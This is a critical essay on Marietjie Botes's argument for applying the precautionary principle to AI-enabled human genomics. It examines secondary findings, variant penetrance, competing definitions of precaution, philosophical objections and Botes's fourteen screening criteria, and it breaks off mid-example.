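# Marietjie Botes on the precautionary principle for regulating human genomics and AI

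## The article and the problem it addresses

Under the precautionary principle, lack of scientific certainty about a serious threat is no reason to put off protective measures. The principle comes from international environmental law. In *Regulating scientific and technological uncertainty*, Botes (2023) proposed applying it to AI-enabled genomics, the use of machine learning to read, interpret or predict from human genetic data. She argued that it suits this field better than risk-based regulation, which sorts activities by level of risk and attaches heavier duties to higher levels. Her criticism is aimed mainly at the European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021, which took the risk-based approach.

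Marietjie Botes is a South African lawyer. According to her LexisNexis author profile, *Dr Marietjie Botes*, she worked for 20 years as an attorney in health, financial and biological technology before leaving for academia in 2019. She studied the regulation of genetic research, health privacy and gene editing at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, then moved to the University of Luxembourg in April 2021. By the time the article came out, she had moved to the Centre for Medical Ethics and Law at Stellenbosch University. The *South African Journal of Science* received the manuscript on 24 October 2022 and published it, after peer review, on 30 May 2023. The article is six pages long, and Botes gives some of its larger claims no more than a sentence.

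### Genomics, machine learning and their problems

Human genomics is the study of the whole human genome, the sequence of more than 3 billion chemical letters of DNA that holds a person's genetic instructions. A place where one person's sequence differs from the usual one is called a variant. Most variants are harmless, some raise the chance of a disease, and geneticists cannot yet classify many of the rest. Manzini and Lee (2023), in *Current and emerging capabilities of AI-powered genomics*, explain that classifying variants is hard with ordinary statistics because one person may carry millions of them, a typical dataset covers few people by comparison, and parts of the genome interact in complex ways. Machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by people, handles such data better. Botes's examples of its use include recognising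 genetic disorders from photographs of faces, predicting how a cancer will progress, and telling disease-causing variants from benign ones.

For the problems that come with all this she relies on a talk that Harry Farmer gave in Barcelona in September 2022, at a meeting of the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health. Farmer was a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the social effects of data and AI. Broad Institute's *Harry Farmer*, his speaker's biography, describes him as the leader of a two-year project on AI and genomics with the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. Botes summarises the talk in a table, which looks like this with the wording simplified:

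| Concern | AI and machine learning | Human genomics |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Mass collection creates incentives to undermine privacy; storage has an environmental cost | Data involve other people too, are hard to anonymise, and have a value that is hard to predict |
| Reliability, unequal accuracy, bias | Yes | Yes |
| Explaining and interpreting results | Yes | |
| Accountability for AI decisions | Yes | |
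| Subjection to AI decisions | Yes | |
| Ownership and benefit | Of AI and its outputs | Of genomic data |
| "Double bind" and "double vulnerability" of genomic data | | Yes |
| Cost and opportunity cost | | Yes |

Botes does not explain the "double bind". *DNA.I* (2023), the first report of Farmer's project, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, explains the privacy entries more clearly. Someone who takes a test for an inherited disease may also reveal a relative's condition. People who share their genome today cannot know what others will be able to learn from it with later methods. A very small amount of genetic data is enough to identify a person, so removing names gives little protection. Botes adds that AI's speed and scale make the older problems worse, and that technology companies and the life sciences have different business models and ethical habits.

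### Secondary findings

Her main genomic example is the secondary finding, a result important to a person's health that turns up in genetic work done for another purpose. She takes much of the reasoning from *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings*, by Koplin, Savulescu and Vears (2020). They imagine a 30-year-old man with a progressive kidney disease who joins a study that will sequence his genome to find the cause. He agrees to be told if the researchers happen to find a variant that puts him at risk of something else. He then asks them to check for variants linked to an inherited heart condition as well, but they decline because that lies outside the study.

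Researchers and ethicists widely accept a duty to tell someone about a serious and treatable risk discovered by accident, but far fewer accept a duty to look for such risks. Koplin and colleagues think that anyone who accepts the first duty should, in principle, accept the second. They derive both from a duty of easy rescue, which requires a person to help when the burden is bearable and the expected benefit (its size and its likelihood) is large relative to that burden. If pushing a button gave a 1 in 60 chance of saving somebody, they argue, one ought to push it. That is close to the share of people who, by one estimate, carry a harmful variant (1.7%) in one of the 56 genes that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) then wanted laboratories to check whenever they sequenced a patient.

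Researchers have no such button yet. A search takes extra analysis and interpretation, and more findings mean more work for the genetic counsellors who explain them. Koplin and colleagues therefore concede that searching is not yet an easy rescue, though they expect it to become one. Botes reports them as saying that the costs far outweigh the likely benefits, which is stronger than what they wrote. Under their test, a search might not be obligatory even if its benefits somewhat outweighed its costs.

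Botes's own contribution is to add AI to the argument. If machine learning makes the search cheap and treatments improve, researchers "may soon acquire" a duty to search, and nobody can say in advance how far the benefits must exceed the costs before that duty applies. The inference is reasonable for the cost of analysis, although the saving is still partial. *Integration of Machine Learning-Based Pathogenicity Prediction and Phenotype Matching Improves Variant Prioritization* (2026) describes a tool that ranks a patient's variants by how likely they are to explain the illness. In adults with kidney disease, the tool reduced the number of variants that needed manual review, but it automatically detected fewer than 60% of the diagnosed cases. Cheaper analysis also does not reduce the cost of counselling, and may raise it by producing more findings.

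Botes writes that some researchers followed the ACMG's non-binding list, while others held back from reporting findings because only a small percentage of disease-linked variants lead to disease. She cites a news item that carried Mount Sinai's press release *Most "Pathogenic" Genetic Variants Have a Low Risk of Causing Disease* (2022), about a study by Iain Forrest, Ron Do and colleagues in New York. They searched the DNA sequences of 72,434 people in two biobanks for 37,780 known variants, then checked each person's health records for the matching disease. Across 5,360 variants that a public database classed as pathogenic, or that software predicted would disable a gene, the average chance of a diagnosis, which geneticists call penetrance, was 6.9%.

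So the study supports her remark about disease. The release contains nothing about researchers' reluctance to report findings, and a study from January 2022 cannot explain their initial reaction to a list from 2013. The ACMG also wrote the list for clinical care, not research, as Koplin and colleagues point out.

The average of 6.9% is also a poor guide to the variants in dispute. In the same study, pathogenic variants of BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes linked to breast cancer, had an average penetrance of 38%, and individual variants ranged from 0% to 100%. *Response to Penetrance estimates of hereditary cancers in a population setting* gives lower figures for cancer by age 60 in UK Biobank, one of the two biobanks, at 33.9% for BRCA1 and 24.4% for BRCA2. Older estimates were higher partly because researchers recruited families and clinic patients, who enter a study because disease is already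 present. *Characterizing the pathogenicity of genetic variants* notes that these groups also share more of the other factors that help a variant cause disease.

The chance of carrying a listed variant is 1.7%, or about 1 in 60. At a penetrance of 38%, the chance of carrying one and developing the disease is about 1 in 155, and at 6.9% it is about 1 in 850. Under the argument from easy rescue, a free button would still be worth pushing at those odds. A real search is less obviously worth it, because it also sends some healthy people for needless scans or surgery. Koplin and colleagues describe a woman who has her ovaries removed because of a BRCA2 variant that geneticists later reclassify as benign. Cheaper computing does not remove these harms unless it also improves the predictions.

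Botes invokes the precautionary principle here as a way to deliver good results fairly to research participants. She does not work out whether it would favor searching or restraint. Precaution could support either, because a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation can both be irreversible.

### What AI-enabled genomics can do now

The technology has advanced since 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence and Genomic Data Analysis*, Blaga, Mihuț and colleagues (2026) describe its use from sequencing to clinical care. The program DeepVariant, which detects variants in raw sequence data, reached 99.1% accuracy for single-letter changes on standard test genomes, and such tools produce fewer false positives than conventional software. AI then helps laboratories decide which unclear variants matter, and computational modelling now accounts for a substantial share of reclassifications. AI also improves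 polygenic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many variants to estimate a person's risk of a common disease, with the best evidence for heart disease, breast cancer and type 2 diabetes. Blaga and colleagues still want experts to make the final decision, because few studies show that better predictions change patients' outcomes.

Unequal accuracy is the best-supported concern in Botes's table. Hassan, Anžel and colleagues report in their September 2026 review, *A safety-centric perspective on innovation and risk*, that genetic databases consist mostly of data from people of European descent, and that risk scores built on them can lose 15–20% of their predictive accuracy in African groups. They add that the gap persists as the datasets grow. This is probably the most pressing concern in the table for a South African lawmaker. The gap is also unlikely to close soon if closing it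 requires local research. In *Artificial intelligence for genomic science*, Rodrigues, Parise and colleagues (2026) traced just 0.57% of publications on AI and genomics to Africa.

The evidence on reliability is mixed. DeepVariant's score comes from reference genomes, and performance drops on larger or more complex variants and can drop when a laboratory uses different equipment. Rodrigues and colleagues reviewed 1,040 studies and found that few had tested a system prospectively at several sites, and that reporting on privacy and fairness was uneven. Hassan and colleagues also support Botes's concern about explanation. They write that it is often unclear whether a large genomic model has captured a biological mechanism or a superficial correlation, and that current methods for interpreting these models are noisy. These reviews contain much less about who owns the data or who gains from it.

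### The argument in outline

Botes does not number her premises. Put in order, they come to something like this:

1. Combining human genomics with AI doubles the uncertainties that the two fields bring.
2. Some of the harms that may follow, to health and to fundamental rights, are serious and irreversible.
3. Risk assessment works only where regulators know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities, so risk-based regulation such as the draft AI Act cannot deal with these uncertainties.
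4. The precautionary principle lets authorities act promptly on incomplete evidence and still leaves room for innovation.
5. A set of screening criteria can pick out the cases that need precaution and leave the others to ordinary risk assessment.

Conclusion: lawmakers should apply the precautionary principle to AI-enabled genomics, and South Africa should write it into any law it makes on such technologies.

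### Do the uncertainties double?

In her abstract, Botes uses the word "double" for the uncertainty created by combining AI and genomics, but in the body of the article she claims only that combined use exacerbates it. She does not measure the uncertainty or explain what she would count. Her table of concerns is the nearest thing to evidence, and it does not show a doubling. Of the eight concerns listed, six apply to AI and five to genomics, with three shared, so adding genomics to AI raises the total from six to eight. The table also has no column for the combination, and some entries, such as the environmental impact of storing data, are not uncertainties.

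One could read her more generously, as saying that the two kinds of uncertainty increase each other. Blaga and colleagues offer some support for this. They describe genomic AI as a chain of steps in which an error or bias at one step can carry through to later ones and amplify the uncertainty there. If a program misreads a variant, a risk score that depends on that variant will be wrong too, and a doctor who sees only the score has little chance of catching the mistake. But the same review also describes AI reducing uncertainty. Models built for single genes, such as the gene behind Wilson disease, help classify variants that laboratories could not classify before. Whether combining AI with genomics leaves a doctor more or less certain seems to depend on the task, and for detecting simple variants it fairly clearly reduces uncertainty.

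Farmer's project examined the ethics of the same question. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Nuffield Council on Bioethics wrote that the issues become "harder to predict, more complex and more numerous" when the two technologies are considered together, which is close to Botes's view. Yet their survey of the academic literature found very few ethical issues that were not already familiar from AI or genomics alone. They attributed this to the newness of the field and predicted, perhaps rightly, that new problems would emerge, for instance from the merging of two industries with different cultures. The project's final report advised against national use of AI-powered genomic prediction in Britain's health service. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace Institute warns NHS against deploying genomics AI* listed the reasons as privacy and ethical issues, discrimination and dependence on private companies.

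Botes asserts that combining AI with genomics doubles the uncertainty, but she does not show it. It is easier to defend the weaker premise that the combination carries over uncertainties from both fields and adds some as errors pass between them. Her case for precaution can rest on this premise, since it needs only enough uncertainty about serious harm to make ordinary risk assessment inadequate. However, the weaker premise does not cover AI-enabled genomics as a whole, so she would have to make the case for each application separately.

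## What the precautionary principle requires and when it applies

Botes accepts that the precautionary principle has no universal definition. She quotes three versions, which cover different harms and require different things of a regulator.

### Three definitions

Governments agreed the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under its Principle 15, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, they may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Botes adds two words to make this "scientific [and technological] certainty", so that doubts about how a program works count in the same way as doubts about what causes a disease. She leaves the end of the sentence unchanged, so her version still covers only environmental degradation and not harms such as a wrong diagnosis or a stolen genome.

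Her second text, Artegodan v Commission (2002), does cover health. In that case, a European Union court called precaution a general principle of Community law that requires authorities to take appropriate measures against "specific potential risks to public health, safety and the environment" and to put those interests above economic ones. Botes attributes the judgment to the Court of Justice, but it came from the court below, then called the Court of First Instance. The manufacturers of slimming drugs had challenged a European Commission order to take the drugs off the market. Although the court endorsed precaution in general, it struck down the order because the Commission had no power to withdraw the drugs and, in any case, had no new evidence against them.

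The third definition comes from an expert group that advised UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, in 2005. It calls for action to avoid or reduce "morally unacceptable harm that is scientifically plausible but uncertain". The full English wording appears in Pandos (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle*, an article by an Australian legal scholar. Harm to people or the environment is morally unacceptable if it meets any one of these conditions:

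- it threatens human life or health;
- it is serious and effectively irreversible;
- it is unfair to present or future generations;
- those who impose it have not adequately considered the human rights of the people affected.

Botes shortens the second condition to "effectively irreversible", omitting the word "serious". This matters because almost any harm is irreversible in some sense. The philosophers John Harris and Søren Holm give the example of blocking a neighbour's driveway so that he has to take a taxi to work. Nobody can undo the inconvenience, but paying for the taxi would make up for it.

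UNESCO's experts also separated plausibility from probability. As Pandos explains, a regulator needs a scientific hypothesis that connects the activity to the harm, but not a figure for how likely the harm is. Regulators must choose a response in proportion to the possible harm, involve the public in that choice, and keep the response under review.

### Weak and strong versions

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, most versions combine an uncertain threat, a harm and a precautionary action, and differ in how they define each. One of the stronger versions comes from a 1998 meeting at Wingspread in the United States, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Side by side, the four texts look like this:

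| Text | Trigger | Consequence | Who must prove their case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Threat of serious or irreversible damage | Uncertainty does not excuse delay in taking cost-effective measures | Not stated |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Threat of harm to health or the environment | Take precautionary measures | The proponent |
| Artegodan, 2002 | Specific potential risks to health, safety or the environment | Take appropriate measures and put protection before economic interests | Not stated in the passage Botes quotes |
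| UNESCO, 2005 | Plausible and morally unacceptable harm | Take action to avoid or reduce the harm | The proponent |

Suppose a company wants to sell hospitals a program that predicts cancer from DNA. Under a weak version of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, a regulator may demand local tests even if no one has yet shown that the program makes dangerous mistakes, but may also decide that the tests cost too much. Under a strong version, the company cannot sell the program until it has shown that the program is safe.

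Botes does not say which version she prefers, but her position falls somewhere between Rio and Wingspread. She wants the benefit of the doubt to go to human health, and she expects scientists and technologists to supply evidence and persuade, but she denies that precaution means rejecting a technology outright. Her position also fits official practice in Europe, where the Health Council of the Netherlands' *Prudent precaution* (2008) warned against equating precaution with a ban. A government can instead restrict an activity, attach conditions to it, develop alternatives or pay for more research.

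### Four states of knowledge

Botes's case against relying on risk assessment comes from Andy Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex. She cites an article of his from 2007, which also exists in an authorised translation, Stirling (2009), in *Ciencia, precaución y evaluación de riesgos*. He asks two things about any decision: whether we know what could happen, and whether we know how likely each outcome is. The answers give four states of knowledge. The examples in this table are from genetics, not from Stirling:

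| State | Outcomes | Probabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Known | Known | Each child of a parent with one copy of the Huntington's disease mutation has a 50% chance of inheriting it |
| Uncertainty | Known | Unknown | A heart disease score built on European data gives an African patient a result that nobody has checked in her population |
| Ambiguity | Disputed | May be known | Members of a family disagree about whether early news of an incurable disease would help or harm them |
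| Ignorance | Not fully known | Not fully known | An edit to an embryo's DNA passes to later generations and affects them in ways nobody has thought of |

A conventional risk assessment multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. This works for Huntington's disease. If 200 children each have one parent with the disease, a health service can expect about 100 of them to inherit the mutation, and can plan for them.

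Under uncertainty, there is no agreed probability to use in the multiplication. Suppose 1,000 people carry a variant that software has flagged as dangerous, and some experts put the chance of illness at 2% while others put it at 40%. The expected number of cases is then 20 or 400. Averaging them gives 210, which neither group believes. Under ambiguity, better probabilities do not help, because people disagree about what to count as harm. Under ignorance, the most important outcome may be missing from the calculation. Stirling gives the hole in the ozone layer and mad cow disease as examples. In both cases, nobody had thought of the danger at first, so nobody had estimated its probability.

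Stirling accepts that experts can always supply a probability if it is only a degree of belief, but points out that equally reasonable experts will supply different figures. He cites 63 detailed studies of the risks and costs of different ways to generate electricity. Each gave apparently precise results, but the ranges overlapped so much that they supported several different rankings. He recommends reporting the range of interpretations openly. His argument is a good one against using a single figure, but a weaker one against risk assessment itself, since an assessor can publish a range too.

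Stirling (2016) adds in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* that the four states usually occur together, and that risk assessment remains the right method wherever its conditions hold. Botes agrees with the second point, but she also writes that quantifying risk, while useful for making laws, "has no rational scientific basis". This goes further than Stirling. In the corresponding passage, he criticises the political pressure for definite figures, which he says has little to do with scientific rationality, but he does not dismiss quantification itself. A genomic program may also involve several states at once. For example, its error rate on standard samples may be well measured while its effect on patients is not. Botes's argument therefore gives regulators a reason to look beyond risk assessment for some parts of a program, but not to abandon it for the rest.

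Nor does the failure of risk assessment settle what to do instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about treating a dying lake. A decision about preventive surgery has the same structure. Let cancer count as −12 and the operation as −5, and suppose that nobody can say which of three cases applies:

| Choice | Surgery would prevent the cancer | No cancer would develop anyway | Cancer develops despite surgery |
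|---|---|---|---|
| Operate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Wait | −12 | 0 | −12 |

One cautious rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It favours waiting, because the worst outcome is −12 with waiting and −17 with surgery. Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option that could fall least far short of the best choice for the same case. Surgery could fall short by at most 5 points and waiting by at most 7, so this rule favours surgery. Each rule has defenders who consider it the correct form of precaution. Botes avoids the dispute by saying that the principle is a general guide and not a decision-making tool, but a doctor or regulator would still have to choose.

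### Is the principle part of the law?

When Botes compares the precautionary principle with the draft AI Act, she writes that the principle "is not codified in legislation". Yet on the same page she reports that France put it into its constitution in 2005. The European treaties contain it as well. European Sources Online's *Ban first, ask questions later* notes that the EC Treaty made it a basis for all decisions on environmental policy, and Article 191 of the present Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union keeps that rule. Even if treaties and constitutions are not legislation in the narrow sense, the EU's general food law of 2002 is, and it has an article on the precautionary principle.

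The principle's status in international law is less settled. UNESCO's *Informe del Grupo de Expertos sobre el principio precautorio* (2005) finds it in the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, and in the operative articles of the biosafety protocol that states adopted in Montreal in 2000. But including the principle in a treaty does not guarantee that it will decide a case. In *Precautionary Principle in Adjudicating Uncertainties*, Gim, Ulibarri and Feldman (2026) studied Japan's release of treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant and found that the law of the sea offers no clear way to prevent the release if Japan meets its duties to monitor and report. Measurements can show that the concentration of radioactive material is low on a given day, but they cannot establish the effects of decades of discharge.

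Botes says that the Rio Declaration brought the principle into South Africa's policy frameworks but that it has had little practical effect. She does not mention the National Environmental Management Act, which put a form of precaution into South African legislation in 1998, 25 years before her article appeared. The Act's principles, which bind organs of state, include "a risk-averse and cautious approach" that takes account of the limits of current knowledge.

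In October 2024 South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal relied partly on the precautionary approach when it set aside the government's approval of a drought-tolerant genetically modified maize developed by Monsanto. The African Centre for Biodiversity, a campaign group, had challenged the approval. The judges faulted officials for accepting too readily the company's case that the maize was safe.

Botes's claim is wrong as a general statement, but a narrower version is easier to defend. The 1998 Act applies to decisions that may significantly affect the environment, so it would not normally cover a hospital's choice of genetic software.

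### Objections to the principle

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues that the strong version forbids both acting and not acting. On his definition, regulators must step in wherever an activity might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the costs. Regulation creates such risks too, for example by keeping a useful medicine from patients, so the principle would also forbid regulating. He regards weak versions as coherent but trivial, because everyone already agrees that regulation doesn't require absolute proof.

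Defenders of the principle reply that hardly anyone holds the version Sunstein attacks. Most formulations apply only to severe harms, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Stirling adds that regulators should examine every option in the same way, including doing nothing. Where one option is clearly more dangerous, this answers the claim that the principle leads to paralysis. It helps less with secondary findings, where both searching and not searching can do irreversible harm. A regulator would then have to compare the harms, as Sunstein recommends.

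The history of asbestos is a good answer to the charge that the weak version is trivial, because even that version would have removed the excuse for waiting. A British factory inspector warned about the dust in 1898, but in 1911 and again in 1917 the responsible department decided that the evidence did not justify further action. The EU and France banned all forms of asbestos only in the late 1990s. UNESCO cites a Dutch study which estimated that a ban in 1965, when the link with the cancer mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have saved about 34,000 lives in the Netherlands compared with a ban in 1993.

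Peterson (2007) raises a different objection, about medical research, in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*. He begins with a 2006 London drug trial in which six healthy volunteers became critically ill after receiving the antibody TGN1412. Peterson thinks such trials must continue, because nobody can learn whether a drug is safe without eventually giving it to people. In his view, the precautionary principle would prohibit most of them, since it forbids proceeding when we know too little about a potentially dangerous activity.

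That is a strong reading of the principle, and the Rio Declaration does not require it. Peterson himself reports that giving the drug to one volunteer and waiting before treating the next would have made the trial safer, and this precaution would not have required a ban.

Peterson's formal argument is harder to dismiss. Suppose one drug causes headaches and occasionally kills. Another kills slightly less often but causes more fevers, which are worse than headaches. A standard assumption about rational choice is that some reduction in deaths would exactly make up for the extra fevers, leaving the two drugs equally good. Under Peterson's minimal precautionary rule, the drug that is less likely to kill is always better, however small the difference, so the two can never be equally good. He concludes that anyone who wants to keep the usual principles of rationality must give up precaution as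 a rule for decisions.

The proof works only if precaution gives deaths this absolute priority. Peterson says all advocates could accept his rule, but a supporter of the Rio Declaration could reasonably refuse, because the declaration refers to cost-effective measures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another objection, that Peterson assumes we can list the outcomes, rank them and compare their likelihoods, whereas advocates propose precaution for cases where we cannot.

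Peterson does accept precaution as a guide to belief. When assessing a hazard, he prefers false alarms to missed dangers, because wrongly believing a substance is harmful is seldom disastrous. This reasoning is plausible for a new chemical but less so for genetic testing, where a false alarm can lead to needless surgery.

In 2002, Harris and Holm thought the precautionary principle was incoherent and a threat to scientific progress. They argued that delay also causes deaths, so a rule against causing harm would forbid its own use. They also argued that uncertainty about genetically modified plants was greatest before anyone had made one. A precautionary regulator would therefore have stopped the work at that point, and nobody could have collected the evidence needed to lift the ban.

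Harris and Holm's argument depends on a demanding version of the principle, in which regulators must effectively prevent the possibility of harm even when it is unlikely and the causal link is weak. If the principle has a higher threshold for evidence and harm, the problem mostly disappears. A laboratory experiment risks less than a field trial, which risks less than commercial planting. A regulator can allow the smaller step and use its results to decide on the next. The philosopher Per Sandin also criticised Harris and Holm for ignoring the context in which people use the principle. Holm answered in *Reply to Sandin* that paradox and paralysis remain even when one takes full account of context. That seems too strong for a principle that allows research to proceed in stages.

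### Heritable genome editing

Changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos is a harder case for these replies, because the change can pass to every later generation. The editing tool CRISPR may cut the genome in the wrong place, cause unwanted changes at the right place, or edit only some of an embryo's cells. Any of these could lead to disease, and the effects on descendants are largely unknown. Pandos accepts that heritable editing meets most of UNESCO's conditions for morally unacceptable harm. But she argues that precaution could still support using it to prevent Huntington's disease, which usually begins after age 30 and kills within 10 to 30 years.

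Botes reasons that inaction also does harm, and that the harm is known in this case because the disease is fatal and has no cure. She would therefore allow research, review the rules regularly and consult the public, especially people who might use the technique. She thinks a blanket moratorium stops being proportionate as editing becomes safe and effective.

Pandos shows convincingly that precaution does not require a permanent ban. Her case for clinical use is weaker because she assumes that doctors already have information about the risks, benefits and costs. That assumption removes much of the uncertainty that made precaution necessary. Once editing is known to be safe, regulators could approve it through ordinary risk assessment.

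She also gives too little weight to the alternatives. If one parent carries a single copy of the mutation, about half of the couple's embryos will be free of it, and a clinic can test embryos and transfer an unaffected one. The International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT) and two other organisations similarly question the medical need in ISCT's *Call for a 10-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing* (2025), because couples at risk of passing on severe diseases have other options.

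The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would apply maximin when probabilities are unknown, the threat is realistic, the riskier option could end unacceptably, and people care little about gains beyond what the safer option provides. For most couples with Huntington's disease in the family, embryo testing already offers a healthy child who is genetically theirs, so editing adds little and precaution favours waiting. The case for waiting is weaker for the rare parent with two copies of the mutation, who will pass it to every child, because editing could offer them a healthy genetic child and embryo testing cannot.

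Research on embryos that nobody will implant creates no descendants, so fear of harming descendants is no reason to forbid it, although some people object to all experiments on human embryos. A new study from Columbia University used base editing, a more precise relative of standard CRISPR, on human embryos. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, describes the study as exciting but still wants a temporary moratorium on heritable editing.

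In 2022 Botes co-authored a study with Donrich Thaldar and others in which 30 South Africans discussed heritable editing over three evenings. Most supported using it against genetic disease and for immunity to tuberculosis and HIV if it was safe and effective, but most opposed using it for enhancement. Thaldar, Botes and their colleagues called for an urgent revision of the national ethics guidelines that prohibited research on heritable editing. This is consistent with her claim that precaution leaves room for innovation. But because the participants could assume the editing was safe, their answers do not show how much uncertainty they would have accepted.

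## The fourteen criteria for deciding when to apply precaution

Botes proposes fourteen screening criteria for identifying cases that need precaution. She mentions them first in her statement of the article's significance, although they take up less than a page and she does not test them on a case.

### The list and its rule

Botes gives the criteria in no particular order. Here they are in plainer words, grouped by subject.

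Harm and benefit:

- risks to life, health or physical integrity
- the presence or absence of "morally acceptable harm"
- benefit to individuals or society
- novel, unintended, unforeseeable, unprecedented or adverse effects
- a clear breach of risk-based concentration thresholds or standards

The state of knowledge:

- the degree and type of scientific and technological uncertainty
- the reliability, accuracy and bias of the AI's genomic predictions
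- doubts about the quality, accuracy, relevance or transparency of the data
- well-founded doubts about the theory, or about whether the model is adequate and applies to the case

Rights and power:

- the effect on people's fundamental rights of telling them about secondary findings
- power asymmetries
- violation of human rights in general

Disagreement:

- differences between individuals or institutions in how they see the risk
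- ethical, legal and social concerns, unfair distribution, or political mobilisation

An application that meets none of these criteria goes to conventional risk assessment. Botes adds that precaution is justified "only when uncertainty is prevalent". Suppose a company obtains exclusive rights to a national collection of genomes and uses it to sell a cancer test with well-known error rates. The deal creates a power asymmetry, which is one of the criteria, so the application does not qualify for conventional risk assessment. But there is little uncertainty about the test, so it does not qualify for precaution either. Botes does not say what should happen to it.

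The most sensible reading is probably that precaution requires both that a criterion is met and that uncertainty is prevalent. But Botes does not say how much uncertainty counts as prevalent, and most of her criteria have the same gap. For example, every application has some "degree" of uncertainty. *Pandemics and the precautionary principle* (2023), which discusses the Swedish inquiry into Covid-19, recommends stating what degree of seriousness is enough to justify action. *The precautionary principle: decision-making under uncertainty*, a 2017 brief for the European Commission, cites a review of EU cases that found it unclear how much uncertainty, and how serious a hazard, justifies invoking the principle.

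### The food-safety framework behind the list

Botes's reference for the list is *A General Framework for the Precautionary and Inclusive Governance of Food Safety*, by Dreyer, Renn and colleagues (2006), with Andy Stirling among the authors. Stirling published a short version of the framework in his 2007 article. Stirling has eleven questions under three headings, and the heading determines what happens next. The examples in the last column are not his:

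| Heading | Questions | What follows | Example from genomics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | Is there clear evidence of cancer-causing, mutagenic or reproductive toxicity? Of virulent pathogens? Of a breach of risk-based limits? | Preventive measures | Tests show that a program misses half of the known dangerous variants in a cancer gene |
| Uncertainty and ignorance | Do scientists doubt the theory, the model or the data? Is the product novel? | Precautionary appraisal | Nobody has tested a risk score on African patients |
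| Socio-political ambiguity | Do people see the risk differently? Do agencies conflict? Do the media amplify the alarm? Are there ethical disputes or political campaigns? | Public deliberation | Families disagree about whether a laboratory should contact relatives |
| None of these | | Conventional risk assessment | A company makes a minor update to a well-tested program |

Renn, Stirling and Müller-Herold (2004) explain the four procedures in more detail in an earlier paper, *The precautionary principle: A new paradigm for risk management and participation*. They propose that when a threat is definitely serious, regulators should presume that they will prevent it unless something outweighs that presumption, such as an overriding benefit. In a precautionary appraisal, regulators compare the product with its alternatives, look at indirect effects and benefits, and expect the proponent to persuade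 them. For ambiguous cases, they bring in the public, for instance through citizen juries. The agency's own staff handle routine cases and normally approve them.

The 2004 version also had a fifth procedure, in which outside experts carried out an extended risk assessment of threats that were complex or large-scale but not scientifically uncertain. Klinke, Dreyer and colleagues (2006) kept complexity as a separate challenge in *Precautionary Risk Regulation in European Governance*.

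Botes condensed eight of Stirling's eleven questions into six criteria, dropped the ones about toxicity, pathogens and the media, and added eight criteria of her own. Several of the additions, including power asymmetries and violations of human rights, also appear in Bernd Stahl's list of ethical problems with AI, which she quotes earlier in the article. The additions make the list more relevant to genomics, since a framework for food safety is little help with privacy or consent. But she left out the three headings, so a regulator can no longer tell from the list which procedure to use.

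The loss matters most for dangers that are already certain. If tests show that a program misses half of the dangerous variants in a cancer gene, under Stirling's framework the regulator presumes that it should be stopped. Under Botes's scheme, the program triggers the list of criteria but fails the test of prevalent uncertainty, because its defect is well established. Precaution would not be justified, and the only other procedure she names is ordinary risk assessment. Her two rules lead to this result, though she surely did not intend it and other laws would probably deal with such a program.

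More laboratory data won't settle disputes about values, such as whether a hospital should tell a woman that her brother's genome suggests she has a high risk of cancer. Stirling would put such questions to the people affected. Botes wants precaution to include methods that bring out the value judgments behind a decision, so her approach leaves room for public deliberation. But it doesn't give a way to identify which cases need deliberation rather than further testing.

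Merging the outcomes also makes the decision look more like a yes-or-no question than it is. The OECD makes this point about energy technologies, where the harder question is which choice is precautionary. Hydropower at first seemed environmentally friendly, but dams turned out to harm fish, marshes and coastal deltas.

### Criteria that fit genomics poorly

Some of the criteria need rewriting before anyone could apply them to a genome. A regulator can limit the milligrams of a contaminant per kilogram of food, but a DNA sequence has no equivalent to these concentration thresholds. The words "or standards" make part of the criterion usable, because a regulator could set a minimum accuracy for a test. But a clear breach of that standard would be a known fault, which is why Stirling lists such breaches under seriousness and not uncertainty.

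"Morally acceptable harm" is probably a slip for UNESCO's "morally unacceptable harm", the term Botes uses just before the list. Even with that correction, "presence or absence" is a problem because every application has one or the other. The criterion should be only whether there is a plausible threat of morally unacceptable harm.

Benefit is an odd reason for precaution because, taken literally, it would make a useful program more suspect than a useless one. Botes presumably wants regulators to weigh benefits against harms. In the model by Renn, Stirling and Müller-Herold, regulators do this after screening, when they compare options or decide whether to relax a restriction.

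A regulator also cannot check in advance for "unforeseeable" effects. Stirling's corresponding question is whether the product has novel features, which an official can answer by examining it.

### Searching stored genomes for secondary findings

Suppose a South African university stores the genomes of 10,000 people who joined a study of kidney disease, and wants an AI system to search them for treatable risks of other diseases. At the rate of 1.7% quoted earlier, 170 participants would carry a variant worth reporting. If the system finds them all but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,830 people, it produces about 98 false alarms, and more than a third of the people it flags do not carry such a variant.

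On a natural reading, this system triggers twelve of the fourteen criteria:

- A false alarm could lead to needless surgery, which is a risk to health, an adverse effect and, if the surgery is serious and irreversible, a morally unacceptable harm.
- Nobody knows how accurate the system is for groups that its training data barely cover. This counts under uncertainty, under bias and, if the sequences were not made to clinical standards, under data quality.
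- Estimates of how often a variant leads to disease change with the population studied, so there are doubts about the model.
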